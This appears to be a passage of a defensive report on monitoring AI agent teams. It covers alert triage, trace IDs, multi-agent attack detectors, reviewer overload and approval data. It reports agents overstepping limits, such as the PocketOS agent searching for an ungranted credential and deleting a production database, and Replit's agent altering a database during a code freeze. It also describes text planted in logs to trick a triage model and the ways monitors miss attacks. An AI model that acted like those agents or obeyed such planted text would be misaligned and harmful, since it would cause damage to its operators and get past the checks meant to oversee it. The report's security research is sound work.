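Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts is a slow way to find such mistakes. In the example, the model dismisses about 29,400 alerts a day, of which one or two are real. An analyst who reviews 300 of them a day would find a real one about every two months.

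Staged attacks are a better test because the company knows which alerts are real. The test still has to include many staged attacks, because a model that misses 5 of 100 could have a true miss rate from about 2% to 11%. The test also has to run through the weekend and include paging the person on call, since that was where Hugging Face's response failed.

#### Planted text

Attackers choose some of the text that appears in logs. The Drift attackers' tool, for example, sent its own name with each request. An attacker could use such text to tell a triage model that the activity is an approved test, much as Costello planted instructions in a support ticket. The model might then lower the alert's severity.

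Filters may miss such text, as ServiceNow's did. A company can limit the damage by taking some decisions away from the model. For example, a fixed rule can page someone whenever a token is used from an unapproved address, whatever the model concludes. The model should also be able to raise an alert's severity more easily than lower it, though too many increases would again leave people with too many alerts to review.

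#### Cost

Using a model to read every call costs far more than using it to read only the alerts. Suppose each alert or call, with its surrounding entries, contains 3,000 words or parts of words, and a provider charges $2 per million. Screening 30,000 alerts would cost $180 a day, while screening all 3 million calls would cost $18,000. The company would therefore need a cheaper detector to choose what the model reads, and anything that detector missed would never reach the model.

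An attacker could also raise the bill by setting off alerts on purpose. A spending cap would limit the cost, but alerts that arrived after the company reached the cap would go unread. It would be safer for the company to switch to simpler rules at that point and tell a person that the model had stopped.

#### Dependence on one provider

A triage system that uses a single hosted model stops working when the provider has an outage or refuses a request. Refusals are most likely when an alert contains real attack code, which is also when the company most needs an answer. The software should mark a refused alert as unreviewed and pass it to a person, because a refusal doesn't mean the event was harmless.

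A second model would help with difficult cases, though Kim and colleagues found that two models can make the same mistakes. A locally run model protects against refusals and outages, but a company may not always be free to use one. Soon after Hugging Face's disclosure, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

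## Detectors that watch the messages and calls of agent teams

A detector that watches a team of agents has to piece together scattered records while the agents are still working, whereas Hugging Face's investigators did so after the intrusion had ended. In 2026, researchers built several such detectors, which analyse how agents influence each other instead of scoring each call alone. These detectors catch most attacks in laboratory tests, but one of the best would probably raise thousands of false alarms a day at a large company.

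### One identifier for the whole workflow

The detector first needs a trace of the whole workflow. The usual method is to give each workflow a random identifier and pass it along with every call. W3C's *Trace Context*, a web standard, puts the identifier in a header, a line of extra information that travels with a web request. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of free tools for recording what software does, follows this standard. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* gives an example:

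```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits are the format version. The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the workflow. The shorter string identifies the step that made the call, and the last two digits hold settings.

At the retailer, the support agent's harness would create a trace ID when the customer's complaint arrived. Each program that receives a call keeps the trace ID, creates an ID for its own step and records the caller's step as the "parent". With shortened IDs, four of the 40 log entries might look like this:

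| Log | Event | Trace ID | Step ID | Parent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Support agent fetches the profile | 4bf9 | b7 | a1 |
| Refund agent's log | Task arrives from the support agent | 4bf9 | c2 | a1 |
| Order system | Refund agent fetches the order | 4bf9 | d5 | c2 |
| Payment service | Refund agent creates the refund | 4bf9 | e8 | c2 |

Step a1 is the support agent's work on the complaint. A search for 4bf9 finds all four entries, and the last column links the payment to the task the support agent sent. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* shows the same method linking a shop's website to its product catalogue.

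The chain breaks if any program fails to pass on the trace ID. According to Uptrace, this usually happens when a program puts work in a queue or starts a parallel task. Agents add more weak points. For example, an agent and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool server produce separate traces by default, warns Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications. MCP now has a convention for carrying the trace ID inside each request. But its Ruby toolkit only passes the ID through, and developers must connect it to their tracing software themselves, according to MCP's *Server Context*.

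Pausing for human approval can also break a trace. DZone, a site for software developers, describes a workflow that stops for a person's confirmation and resumes in a different copy of the program. Without a shared identifier, the two halves of the workflow look like unrelated requests.

The trace ID may also not be passed outside the company. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies consider withholding it from outside services, because it might reveal how their internal systems work. Support for trace IDs also varies between cloud services, and Google Cloud tells customers how to request it for services that lack it. If an outside firm runs the retailer's payment service, the entry recording the outgoing payment is the most likely to lack a trace ID.

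### Why a complete log may not reveal the cause

If every entry has its trace ID, the log shows that the refund agent paid £64 after receiving a task from the support agent, but not why it paid £64 instead of £32. The support agent left out the amount, the refund agent didn't ask for it, and the finance department allowed payments without it. Changing any one of these might have prevented the mistake.

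In their review of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues point out that a trace can show where harm travelled without establishing which interaction caused it. They recommend recording which events depended on which, then testing the suspected cause by replaying the workflow or removing part of it. Of the 44 evaluation studies they examined, 20 used full traces, but only one of those reported an explicit graph of dependencies.

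The retailer could replay the refund 20 times with the original message and 20 times with "£32" added, using a fake payment service. If the refund agent nearly always paid £64 in the first set and £32 in the second, leaving out the amount caused the £64 refund. A single replay wouldn't be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same message.

### A team of agents as a graph

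Many detectors represent a team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and a directed edge, drawn as an arrow, shows that one agent sends messages to another. Suppose the retailer adds an audit agent. The support agent sends tasks to the refund agent, which replies to the support agent and reports each payment to the audit agent. An adjacency matrix records these links with a 1 and missing links with a 0:

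```
                to support   to refund   to audit
from support        0            1           0
from refund         1            0           1
from audit          0            0           0
```

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between agents. The new matrix has a 1 where the support row meets the audit column, because a false statement can travel from the support agent through the refund agent to the audit agent. A detector can also replace the 1s with numbers that measure how strongly one agent affects another.

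### Transcript judges and earlier graph methods

The simplest detector for a team is a judge, a language model that reads the agents' messages and decides whether something is wrong. A judge that reads one turn at a time can miss a problem that builds up slowly. Reading the full transcript gives the judge more evidence, but by then it is too late to stop the agents.

Graph methods detect agents that behave unusually given their connections. G-Safeguard, from 2025, turns each agent's output into a list of numbers and uses a graph neural network to combine it with the outputs of neighbouring agents. It learns from runs in which people have labelled the harmful agents. BlindGuard, from the same year, learns only from normal runs. Both cut off the agents they flag, which would stop all refunds if the retailer's only refund agent were flagged.

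These methods also work best when agents take turns in fixed rounds. Xu, Tan and colleagues (*When Agents Go Rogue*, 2026) tested graph detectors on agents that start whenever a task arrives, as the retailer's do. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.72 to 0.38. Xu and colleagues' own detector scored 0.93 in the same conditions. It reads the numbers inside the language model as the model produces text. Providers of hosted models such as Claude don't give customers access to those numbers, so a company could use this detector only with models it runs itself.

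### How CASPIAN follows influence between agents

CASPIAN, a detector that Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) describe in *CASPIAN*, looks for influence that grows and spreads through a team. It works as follows:

1. It converts the logs into events, each with a source agent, a target agent and one of four channels: messages, shared memory, tools or execution. Execution covers signs such as delays, errors and the amount of text a model processes.
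2. For each pair of agents and each channel, it predicts the target's behaviour from the target's own past. It then measures how much the source's activity explains of whatever the prediction missed.
3. It puts these scores in a matrix, combines the four channels and adjusts for agents that have a lot of contact with others.
4. After each turn, it calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. They measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the second strongest.
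5. It starts a watch if λ₁ and the sum of the two values have both risen and the gap between them has narrowed.
6. It raises an alert at once if the pattern has changed abruptly or spread across channels, and if a strong enough route runs through the team. Otherwise it waits a few turns, and raises an alert if the watch conditions held for at least half of them and the pattern changed or spread in that time.

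The formula for the gap is:

gap = 1 − λ₂ ÷ λ₁

Suppose λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The sum grows from 1.2 to 1.8 and the gap narrows from 0.8 to 0.5, so CASPIAN begins a watch. If it doesn't raise an alert at once, it sets the waiting period to 1 divided by the gap, which is two turns here.

In the paper's account of this method, "causal" means that one agent's activity helps predict another's. This is weaker evidence than a replay, because if two agents react to the same customer complaint, one may appear to influence the other.

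The checks in step 6 may also filter out less than they seem to. The published formula counts a change as abrupt if the relative change in λ₂ ÷ λ₁ is larger than the narrowing of the gap. Since λ₂ ÷ λ₁ is never above 1, almost any narrowing passes. The formula for a strong route allows a route with a single link, and the strongest link always passes. If the program followed both formulas literally, nearly every watch would become an alert. But removing the route check changed the test results, so the program is probably stricter than the formulas.

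### CASPIAN's test results

Venkatesh and colleagues used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones from two benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena. They ran each scenario on four systems for building agent teams, 2,908 runs in total, mostly with GPT-5.4 as the agents' model. Some attacks changed the agents' goals through messages, some spread through tools and memory, and others made several agents act together. The table gives the results for AutoGen, one of the four systems. Its detection figures are for a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

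| Detector | Attacks detected | Attacks caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for single messages | 28% | 20% |
| Judge reading one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Judge reading the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Judge reading the full transcript | 71% | Not applicable |
| G-Safeguard | 62% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

Across all four systems, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks and caught 74% within five turns. Its detection rates for one system, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. The comparison with other detectors gives 84%, but the breakdown by type of attack gives 72% to 76%. The overall 79% is consistent with the lower figures, so it is safer to use.

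Venkatesh and colleagues calculated the 5% false positive rate after the runs, using the highest score in each complete run, while the five-turn figures come from the alerts that CASPIAN raised during the runs. They give no false positive rate for those live alerts. In one group of LLM Debate attacks, the live alerts caught 79% within five turns, but the score calculated afterwards caught only 76% at any point. This suggests that the live false positive rate may be above 5%.

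CASPIAN also depends heavily on complete traces. Its overall detection rate fell from 79% to 61% when it had only messages. Adding memory and tools raised the rate to 75%, and adding the execution channel brought it back to 79%.

CASPIAN needs little computing because it makes no extra requests to a language model. Running on a single Nvidia A100 processor, it added between 84 and 287 milliseconds per turn. This was less than 1% of the running time, but those turns took 13 to 30 seconds. The retailer's agents take about a second per turn and seven turns per refund, so even 84 milliseconds per turn would add about 0.6 seconds to an eight-second job. That would be acceptable for most refunds.

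The delay before an alert matters more. CASPIAN took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the first signs of spreading influence to confirm an attack and identify the agents involved. The refund agent runs its loop only three times, so the money could easily be gone before the alert.

CASPIAN labels the agent with the most outgoing influence at the start as the origin of the attack. It also labels an amplifier, which sends out much more influence than it receives, and a bridge, which both receives and passes on a lot. It identified the origin correctly in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and system, but got all three agents right in only 33% to 51%. An investigator could start with the agent labeled as the origin, but a company that automatically shut that agent down would choose the wrong one in roughly one case in five.

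### How SAIGuard tests a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each message back, estimates how it would affect the team, and delivers it only if the effect looks normal. In a small trial with six agents, the researchers had found that an attack through a tool changed each agent's state by at most 3%, but the whole team's state by 52%. A detector that looks at agents one by one could miss such an attack.

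SAIGuard doesn't run the agents to see what they would do. It uses a much cheaper approximation:

1. It turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a list of numbers.
2. It adds the new message to the recipient's list.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's list using those of its neighbours. Each layer stands for one round of communication, and the tested version has two layers.
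4. It combines the agents' lists into one for the whole team.
5. A second network, trained only on harmless runs, tries to reconstruct the lists. Unusual states are harder to reconstruct, so they produce larger errors.
6. If the error for any agent or for the whole team is above a threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to write it again.

The threshold comes from the errors in harmless runs:

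threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. If the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19, and SAIGuard would stop a message with an error of 0.25. The factor 1.4826 makes the rule match the three-standard-deviation rule when errors follow a bell curve.

Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight agents with three attack instances in each, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. The four types of attack were planted instructions, malicious tool results, poisoned memory and altered messages. The researchers arranged the agents in chains, trees, stars and random networks, and compared SAIGuard with six graph methods. The averages for the best four defences were:

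| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 64% |
| BlindGuard | 20% | 76% |
| G-Safeguard | 17% | 80% |
| XG-Guard | 17% | 80% |
| SAIGuard | 5% | 90% |

Most of the improvement was on poisoned-memory attacks, 3% of which succeeded against SAIGuard and 39% against the next best method. On planted instructions, SAIGuard was barely better than XG-Guard (8% versus 9%), and G-Safeguard did better in star-shaped and random teams. SAIGuard also had an advantage because, when it found a malicious instruction, the test software replaced it with a harmless one, while the other methods typically cut off the agent. A company may not have a harmless replacement ready.

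On the poisoned-memory task, SAIGuard detected 99% of harmful messages with a precision of 98%. Shi and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, but these figures imply a rate of about 1% if three-eighths of the messages were harmful, matching the ratio of attacks to agents. The threshold rule gives a similar estimate. If each message has to pass nine independent scores (one per agent and one for the team), each with a 1 in 740 chance of a false alarm, about 1.2% of harmless messages would fail. If only one message in 2,500 were harmful, a 1% false positive rate would reduce precision from 98% to about 4%.

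Shi and colleagues also don't report the delay per message or the running cost. Both are probably modest, since the approximation uses small networks, but every message has to wait for it. This wait lets SAIGuard stop a harmful request before it reaches the refund agent, whereas CASPIAN can detect the request only after its effects appear.

### Detecting mistakes without an attacker

A business also needs to catch ordinary mistakes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on agents' own errors, but did not include CASPIAN or SAIGuard. Teams of agents solved puzzles in imaginary escape rooms, which required choosing the order of the puzzles, reading clues, doing calculations and using tools. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so software could label each mistake. The data set contained 17,180 steps, 20% of them wrong. The researchers set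 aside a fifth of the steps to test the detectors.

Ma and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. XGBoost, a general machine learning method that doesn't use the graph, scored highest at 0.88, followed by another general method at 0.86 and G-Safeguard at 0.83. All three learned from fully labelled examples of mistakes, which a company would have to produce for its own agents. Without examples, judges based on Google's Gemma 4 models scored only 0.54 to 0.60. Running language models as detectors also cost about 100 times as much as running conventional methods.

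Planning mistakes were the hardest to detect. When agents chose the wrong puzzle to work on, the average score across methods was 0.51, about the same as guessing. An orchestrator's mistakes in dividing up a task may be just as hard to detect. The first mistake in a chain was slightly harder to detect than a similar isolated mistake, while mistakes in the middle were often easier. An alert may therefore point to a consequence of the original error rather than the error itself.

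Depending on the agents' model, between 8% and 30% of wrong steps occurred in puzzles that the team still solved. Alerts about those steps would be correct, but many wouldn't be worth an analyst's time.

CASPIAN and SAIGuard would probably both miss the retailer's £64 refund. The vague request was an ordinary message between two agents that often exchange similar ones, and it didn't set off a growing pattern of influence. An end-to-end check of the amount would use fewer resources and be more reliable.

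### From the benchmark to 75,000 workflows a day

CASPIAN's benchmark had more than three attacks for every harmless scenario. With a detection rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 5%, CASPIAN would flag about 441 of the 558 attacks and eight of the 169 harmless scenarios, so about 98% of its alerts would be for actual attacks.

The company in the earlier example runs 75,000 workflows a day, of which 30 are harmful. At the same 5% false-alert rate, CASPIAN would raise about 3,750 false alerts a day and flag about 24 of the harmful workflows. Only about 0.6% of its alerts would be real, because harmful workflows are so rare. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 630 hours a day, or the full working day of 79 analysts.

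The company could raise the threshold, but nobody knows how many attacks CASPIAN would then miss. Cutting false alerts to 75 a day would require a false positive rate of 0.1%. The benchmark is too small to measure that rate, because its 676 harmless runs would produce fewer than one false alert on average. The company could instead use CASPIAN only on its riskiest workflows. If it chose 2,000 a day, the 5% rate would produce about 100 false alerts, which two or three analysts could review, but CASPIAN would miss any harm in the other 73,000.

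The wider research record has similar gaps. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluation studies, and only 16 tested a defence. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things, so a 60% rate in one study may not mean the same as 60% in another. In 42 of the 44, the team's members stayed the same throughout, whereas companies add and replace agents. Yang and colleagues also found less testing of recovery than of prevention. Recovery matters because blocking the source of a false claim doesn't remove the claim from the memories and records that already contain it.

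Venkatesh and colleagues also did not test CASPIAN against attackers who adapt their behaviour to avoid it.

### What a convincing field trial would measure

In a field trial, the detector should first monitor real work without blocking anything. The company would set the threshold in advance, review every alert, and check a random sample of workflows that raised none. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 harmless workflows in a row without a false alarm. The company in the example handles that many in an hour, but an hour's work may be unusually uniform, so the trial should last several weeks and include a busy sale and the launch of a new agent.

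To measure the detection rate, the company would have to add staged cases, using test accounts and fake payments. These should include ordinary mistakes, such as a missing refund amount, as well as attacks. With 400 staged cases, a measured detection rate of 80% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

The trial should also measure how many alerts arrive before the irreversible step. The company could take a sample of the alerts that name a responsible agent, replay those runs with that agent's message corrected, and check whether the outcome changes. The trial should record how many traces were incomplete, since CASPIAN's results depend on having data from every channel.

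The company should also test cheaper controls on the cases used to test the detector. If a daily refund limit and a check against the customer's form stop most of the same losses, the detector may not be worth its cost. If the detector catches more, the company could let it block actions in a small share of real workflows and count how many legitimate jobs it delays or stops.

The company would need to repeat part of the trial whenever it changed the agents' model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one Gemma judge's score varied by 0.38 depending on which model the agents used.

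## Official guidance and the limits of human review

A detector prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on its alerts in time, and official guidance relies on people for much of this work. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advised companies to require human approval before an agent does anything with serious consequences. They also admitted that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

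### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds, and the cases described so far include an example of each:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | PocketOS's token could delete a database, though Crane created it to manage web addresses |
| Design and configuration | A company sets up or connects its agents insecurely | ServiceNow's default settings let agents enlist each other |
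| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions | Replit's agent changed a database during a code freeze |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a fault | AI Village's agents spent four days looking for an invented mailing list |
| Accountability | It is hard to tell which decision caused the result | The retailer's agents refunded £64 instead of £32 |

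The categories overlap, so the list is more useful for checking a planned system than for counting incidents. At PocketOS, for example, the token gave too much access, Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, and the agent searched for a credential it had not been given.

The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to all the files, so it does both, and the company may lose evidence of an attack. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

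Monitoring is the weakest part of the plan. The agencies warn that malicious behaviour and invented answers may go unnoticed when agents work faster than the people watching them. Agents' logs are also large, repetitive and loosely structured, so useful signals are hard to extract. Yet the agencies want companies to record prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions, which will make the logs even larger. These records can help investigators, as Hugging Face's reconstruction showed, but they won't help a person intervene during an eight-second workflow.

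### Whether "low-risk tasks only" fits current use

The agencies say companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand the agents' access gradually. They also suggest that companies ask whether a repetitive process is needed before giving it to an agent.

The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents for internal work that people could check, such as code and research, or for narrow customer-facing jobs with strict limits. But even a narrow job can involve sensitive data. An agent that processes insurance claims reads medical or financial details, and a retailer's support agent reads postal addresses and past complaints.

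Other uses are clearly outside the advice. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. A company that followed the advice literally would have to withdraw many agents already in use.

The advice is also based on the risk of whole tasks, but a task that looks low-risk can contain a high-risk action. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the production database. The agencies partly address this by telling companies to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to stop agents from moving from low-risk work into anything riskier. These instructions are more useful than a rule about tasks because a company can enforce them when an agent acts.

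### How a company loses control at each boundary

In August 2026 the Australian government published the Gradient Institute's framework, in which Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers according to the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The retailer's support and refund agents | Buyers' and sellers' agents in a marketplace with agreed rules | An agent that deals with unknown agents on the web |
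| Identifying an agent | The company issues every identity | Members need a shared identity system | Nobody can require every agent to identify itself |
| Tracing a failure | The company can log every step | Members have to join their separate logs | The company may have only its own side |
| Testing | The company can test the whole system | Members have to test together | Other agents are unknown and keep changing |
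| Stopping an agent | The company can stop them all | The company can stop its own, and the marketplace may suspend others | The company can stop only its own |

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Partway through several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A manager could cancel the order if it were between two departments of one company, but here the seller is entitled to rely on the deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

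The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check the limit again before committing. The marketplace could also have required a cooling-off period, which the buyer can't impose alone. An open environment may have no marketplace to require one, so Reid and colleagues advise companies there to assume that any other agent may be hostile and to restrict what their own agents can do.

A company can enter a higher tier without noticing. The retailer built its web chat for people, but a customer may send an agent to complain about the kettle. The retailer then has an agent in its system that it doesn't govern and may not recognise as an agent. Limits per customer also become less reliable. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A rule of one refund per customer per week does little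 if one person can appear as a thousand customers, but a daily limit on total refunds would still work.

### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents act faster than reviewers can examine their actions. They describe several ways review then gets worse. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust a system's output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve requests automatically. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. A company may not notice, because all of this can happen long before a harmful action gets through.

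Simple arithmetic shows when a team has reached its limit:

reviewers needed = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600 ÷ target load

Suppose a company's agents send 200 approval requests an hour and each takes 90 seconds to review. That is five hours of work every hour, enough to fully occupy five reviewers. To keep their load below 80%, the company needs seven.

Reviewers need the spare time because requests don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, five reviewers would fall further and further behind. With six, each request would wait 53 seconds on average, and with seven, about 15 seconds. Even with seven, an eight-second refund would take nearly two minutes, including the wait and the review.

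If the number of agents doubles and requests double with it, to 400 an hour, ten reviewers would have to work constantly to keep up, and 13 would be needed to keep them busy less than 80% of the time. The original seven can handle only 280 requests an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 960 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait nearly three and a half hours.

The seven reviewers could also keep up by spending 63 seconds on each request instead of 90. This is probably more common, because people complain about a long queue but usually don't notice a hurried review.

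Approval requests may also grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if each pair produces requests at the same rate, doubling the agents roughly quadruples the work. For the company with 75,000 workflows a day, one 90-second approval per workflow would take 1,875 hours of review a day. The company would need nearly 300 reviewers working eight-hour days for each to spend less than 80% of their time on approvals.

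### Measures for keeping review useful

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, which can vary with the risk of the requests. When requests exceed it, the company slows its agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Seven people with an 80% limit can review 224 requests an hour, so the system would hold the agents to that rate. This is unpopular because the agents can then work only as fast as the reviewers allow.

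Risk tiers ease the problem by letting software approve small, reversible actions, so that people review only the rest. If 10% of the 400 hourly requests go to people, five reviewers can spend five minutes on each and be busy only 67% of the time. However, the mistaken £64 refund would almost certainly be in the tier that nobody reviews. A company that uses tiers has to accept some small losses, and it needs a limit on their total.

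Seeded errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The company adds requests that it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewers reject, and blocks any they approve from running. If 1% of the 1,600 requests in an eight-hour day were seeded, the team would see 16 a day, or 320 in 20 working days. If the team caught 80% of them, that rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points for the team, but only to within about 12 for each of the seven reviewers. Reviewing the seeded requests would take 24 minutes a day, which seems a short time for finding out whether reviewers would catch errors in the other 1,584.

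Reviewers also need authority to stop work. A reviewer who can reject a request but can't pause the agent may see the same request again in another form. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token in another service, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way, so reviewers need a way to do both.

Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions to people to preserve human skills. They present all these measures as options and do not report how well the measures work in practice.

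### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most detailed data on how people respond to approval requests. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

The approval rate alone is a very poor measure of a reviewer's attention. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a careful reviewer rejects exactly those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer's approval rate would be just 0.1 points lower than that of someone who approved everything.

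Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. This suggests that people engage when they have a real decision to make. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because someone may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

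This is fairly strong evidence of inattention, because the command was dangerous by design. The decline within sessions fits fatigue better than automation bias, which should affect the first request too. The decline could also reflect a reasonable guess that the 51st request would be as harmless as the previous 50. Testers who got through more than 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with software.

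A company that wants to know why its own approval rate is high could collect four kinds of data:

- The share of seeded harmful requests that reviewers reject.
- The results of a second, unhurried review of approved requests. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%.
- The time people take. Nobody reads a 30-line command in one second.
- Approval rates for different levels of risk. Attentive reviewers should reject more deletions than spelling corrections.

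Too many approval requests also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI similarly warns that people may turn to less controlled tools when controls get in the way of legitimate work.

### Software that approves actions

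Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to judge each risky action before it runs. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because a sub-agent's monitor would otherwise treat the orchestrator's instruction as if the user had written it.

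In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding tired human reviewers to auto mode would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

Auto mode did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

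Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, and because another model graded the harm.

The software also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones. At that rate, a session of 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the software is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure if Gusto's sessions are about that long. Like the approval rate, the number of blocks means little until someone checks which ones were right. A false alarm is at least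 less disruptive here than in a security team's queue, because the agent usually just tries another route.

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes running three or four sessions at once without approving each step, but returning to manual review for work that affects other teams. This applies risk tiers on a small scale and saves human attention for the few decisions that need it.

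Plan review has a similar effect because the reviewer makes one larger decision before the work starts. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic acknowledges that this works only while plans are short enough to read. A plan also can't include actions the agent doesn't expect to take. The PocketOS agent probably would not have listed finding another token and deleting a volume as a step, so companies also need a check on individual actions.

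Anthropic also trains its models to ask when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. But the agencies say that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, never the agent. They are right about actions with serious consequences. Neither agent in the £64 refund asked for clarification, because neither recognised that anything was missing.

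### NIST, OWASP and OpenAI

In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked, among other things, where established security practices might not suit agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported the answers in May. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of security still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, information sharing and standards. The summary reports opinions, many of them from people with products to sell, and doesn't test whether any practice works.

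OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a Top 10 for agents. The agencies recommend using OWASP's work to plan for threats, and OpenAI cites the list as one of the frameworks that extend older security practice to agents. Reid and colleagues draw on it when they advise rechecking an agent's authority at each privileged step. A list like this can help a company decide what to test, but not how many reviewers it needs.

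OpenAI's guide is closer to an operating manual. It has five principles:

- Give each agent its own identity, separate from its user's.
- Limit its authority to the task.
- Treat everything it reads as untrusted.
- Enforce limits outside the model and record what happens.
- Plan each deployment around where the agent runs and what it can reach.

OpenAI also advises that an approval request should show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, as well as the name of the tool. The retailer's request would then say "pay £64 to this customer, who asked for £32" instead of "use the payment service". Clearer requests would probably improve reviewers' attention more than another reminder to be careful, though OpenAI provides no data on this.

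The three differ mainly in purpose, and they contain little about staffing. Of the official and industry documents discussed here, only the framework by Reid and colleagues treats human attention as having a measurable capacity.

### Whether established security practice is enough

The agencies argue that companies should manage agents within their existing security programmes. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so limited permissions, monitoring and incident response still apply. The cases largely support this, because methods much older than AI agents worked in two of them. A restriction on internet addresses protected Okta from the Drift attackers, and separate backups saved PocketOS's data.

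Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, calls securing agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from past security problems. Anthropic makes the most specific case for this view in its submission. The US government's standard definition of a security incident covers events that occur "without lawful authority", and all seven examples in NIST's incident guide begin with an attacker. An agent that uses its own valid permissions to do something harmful doesn't fit the definition or the examples. A company that followed the definition strictly might not investigate the Replit deletion, because nobody broke in.

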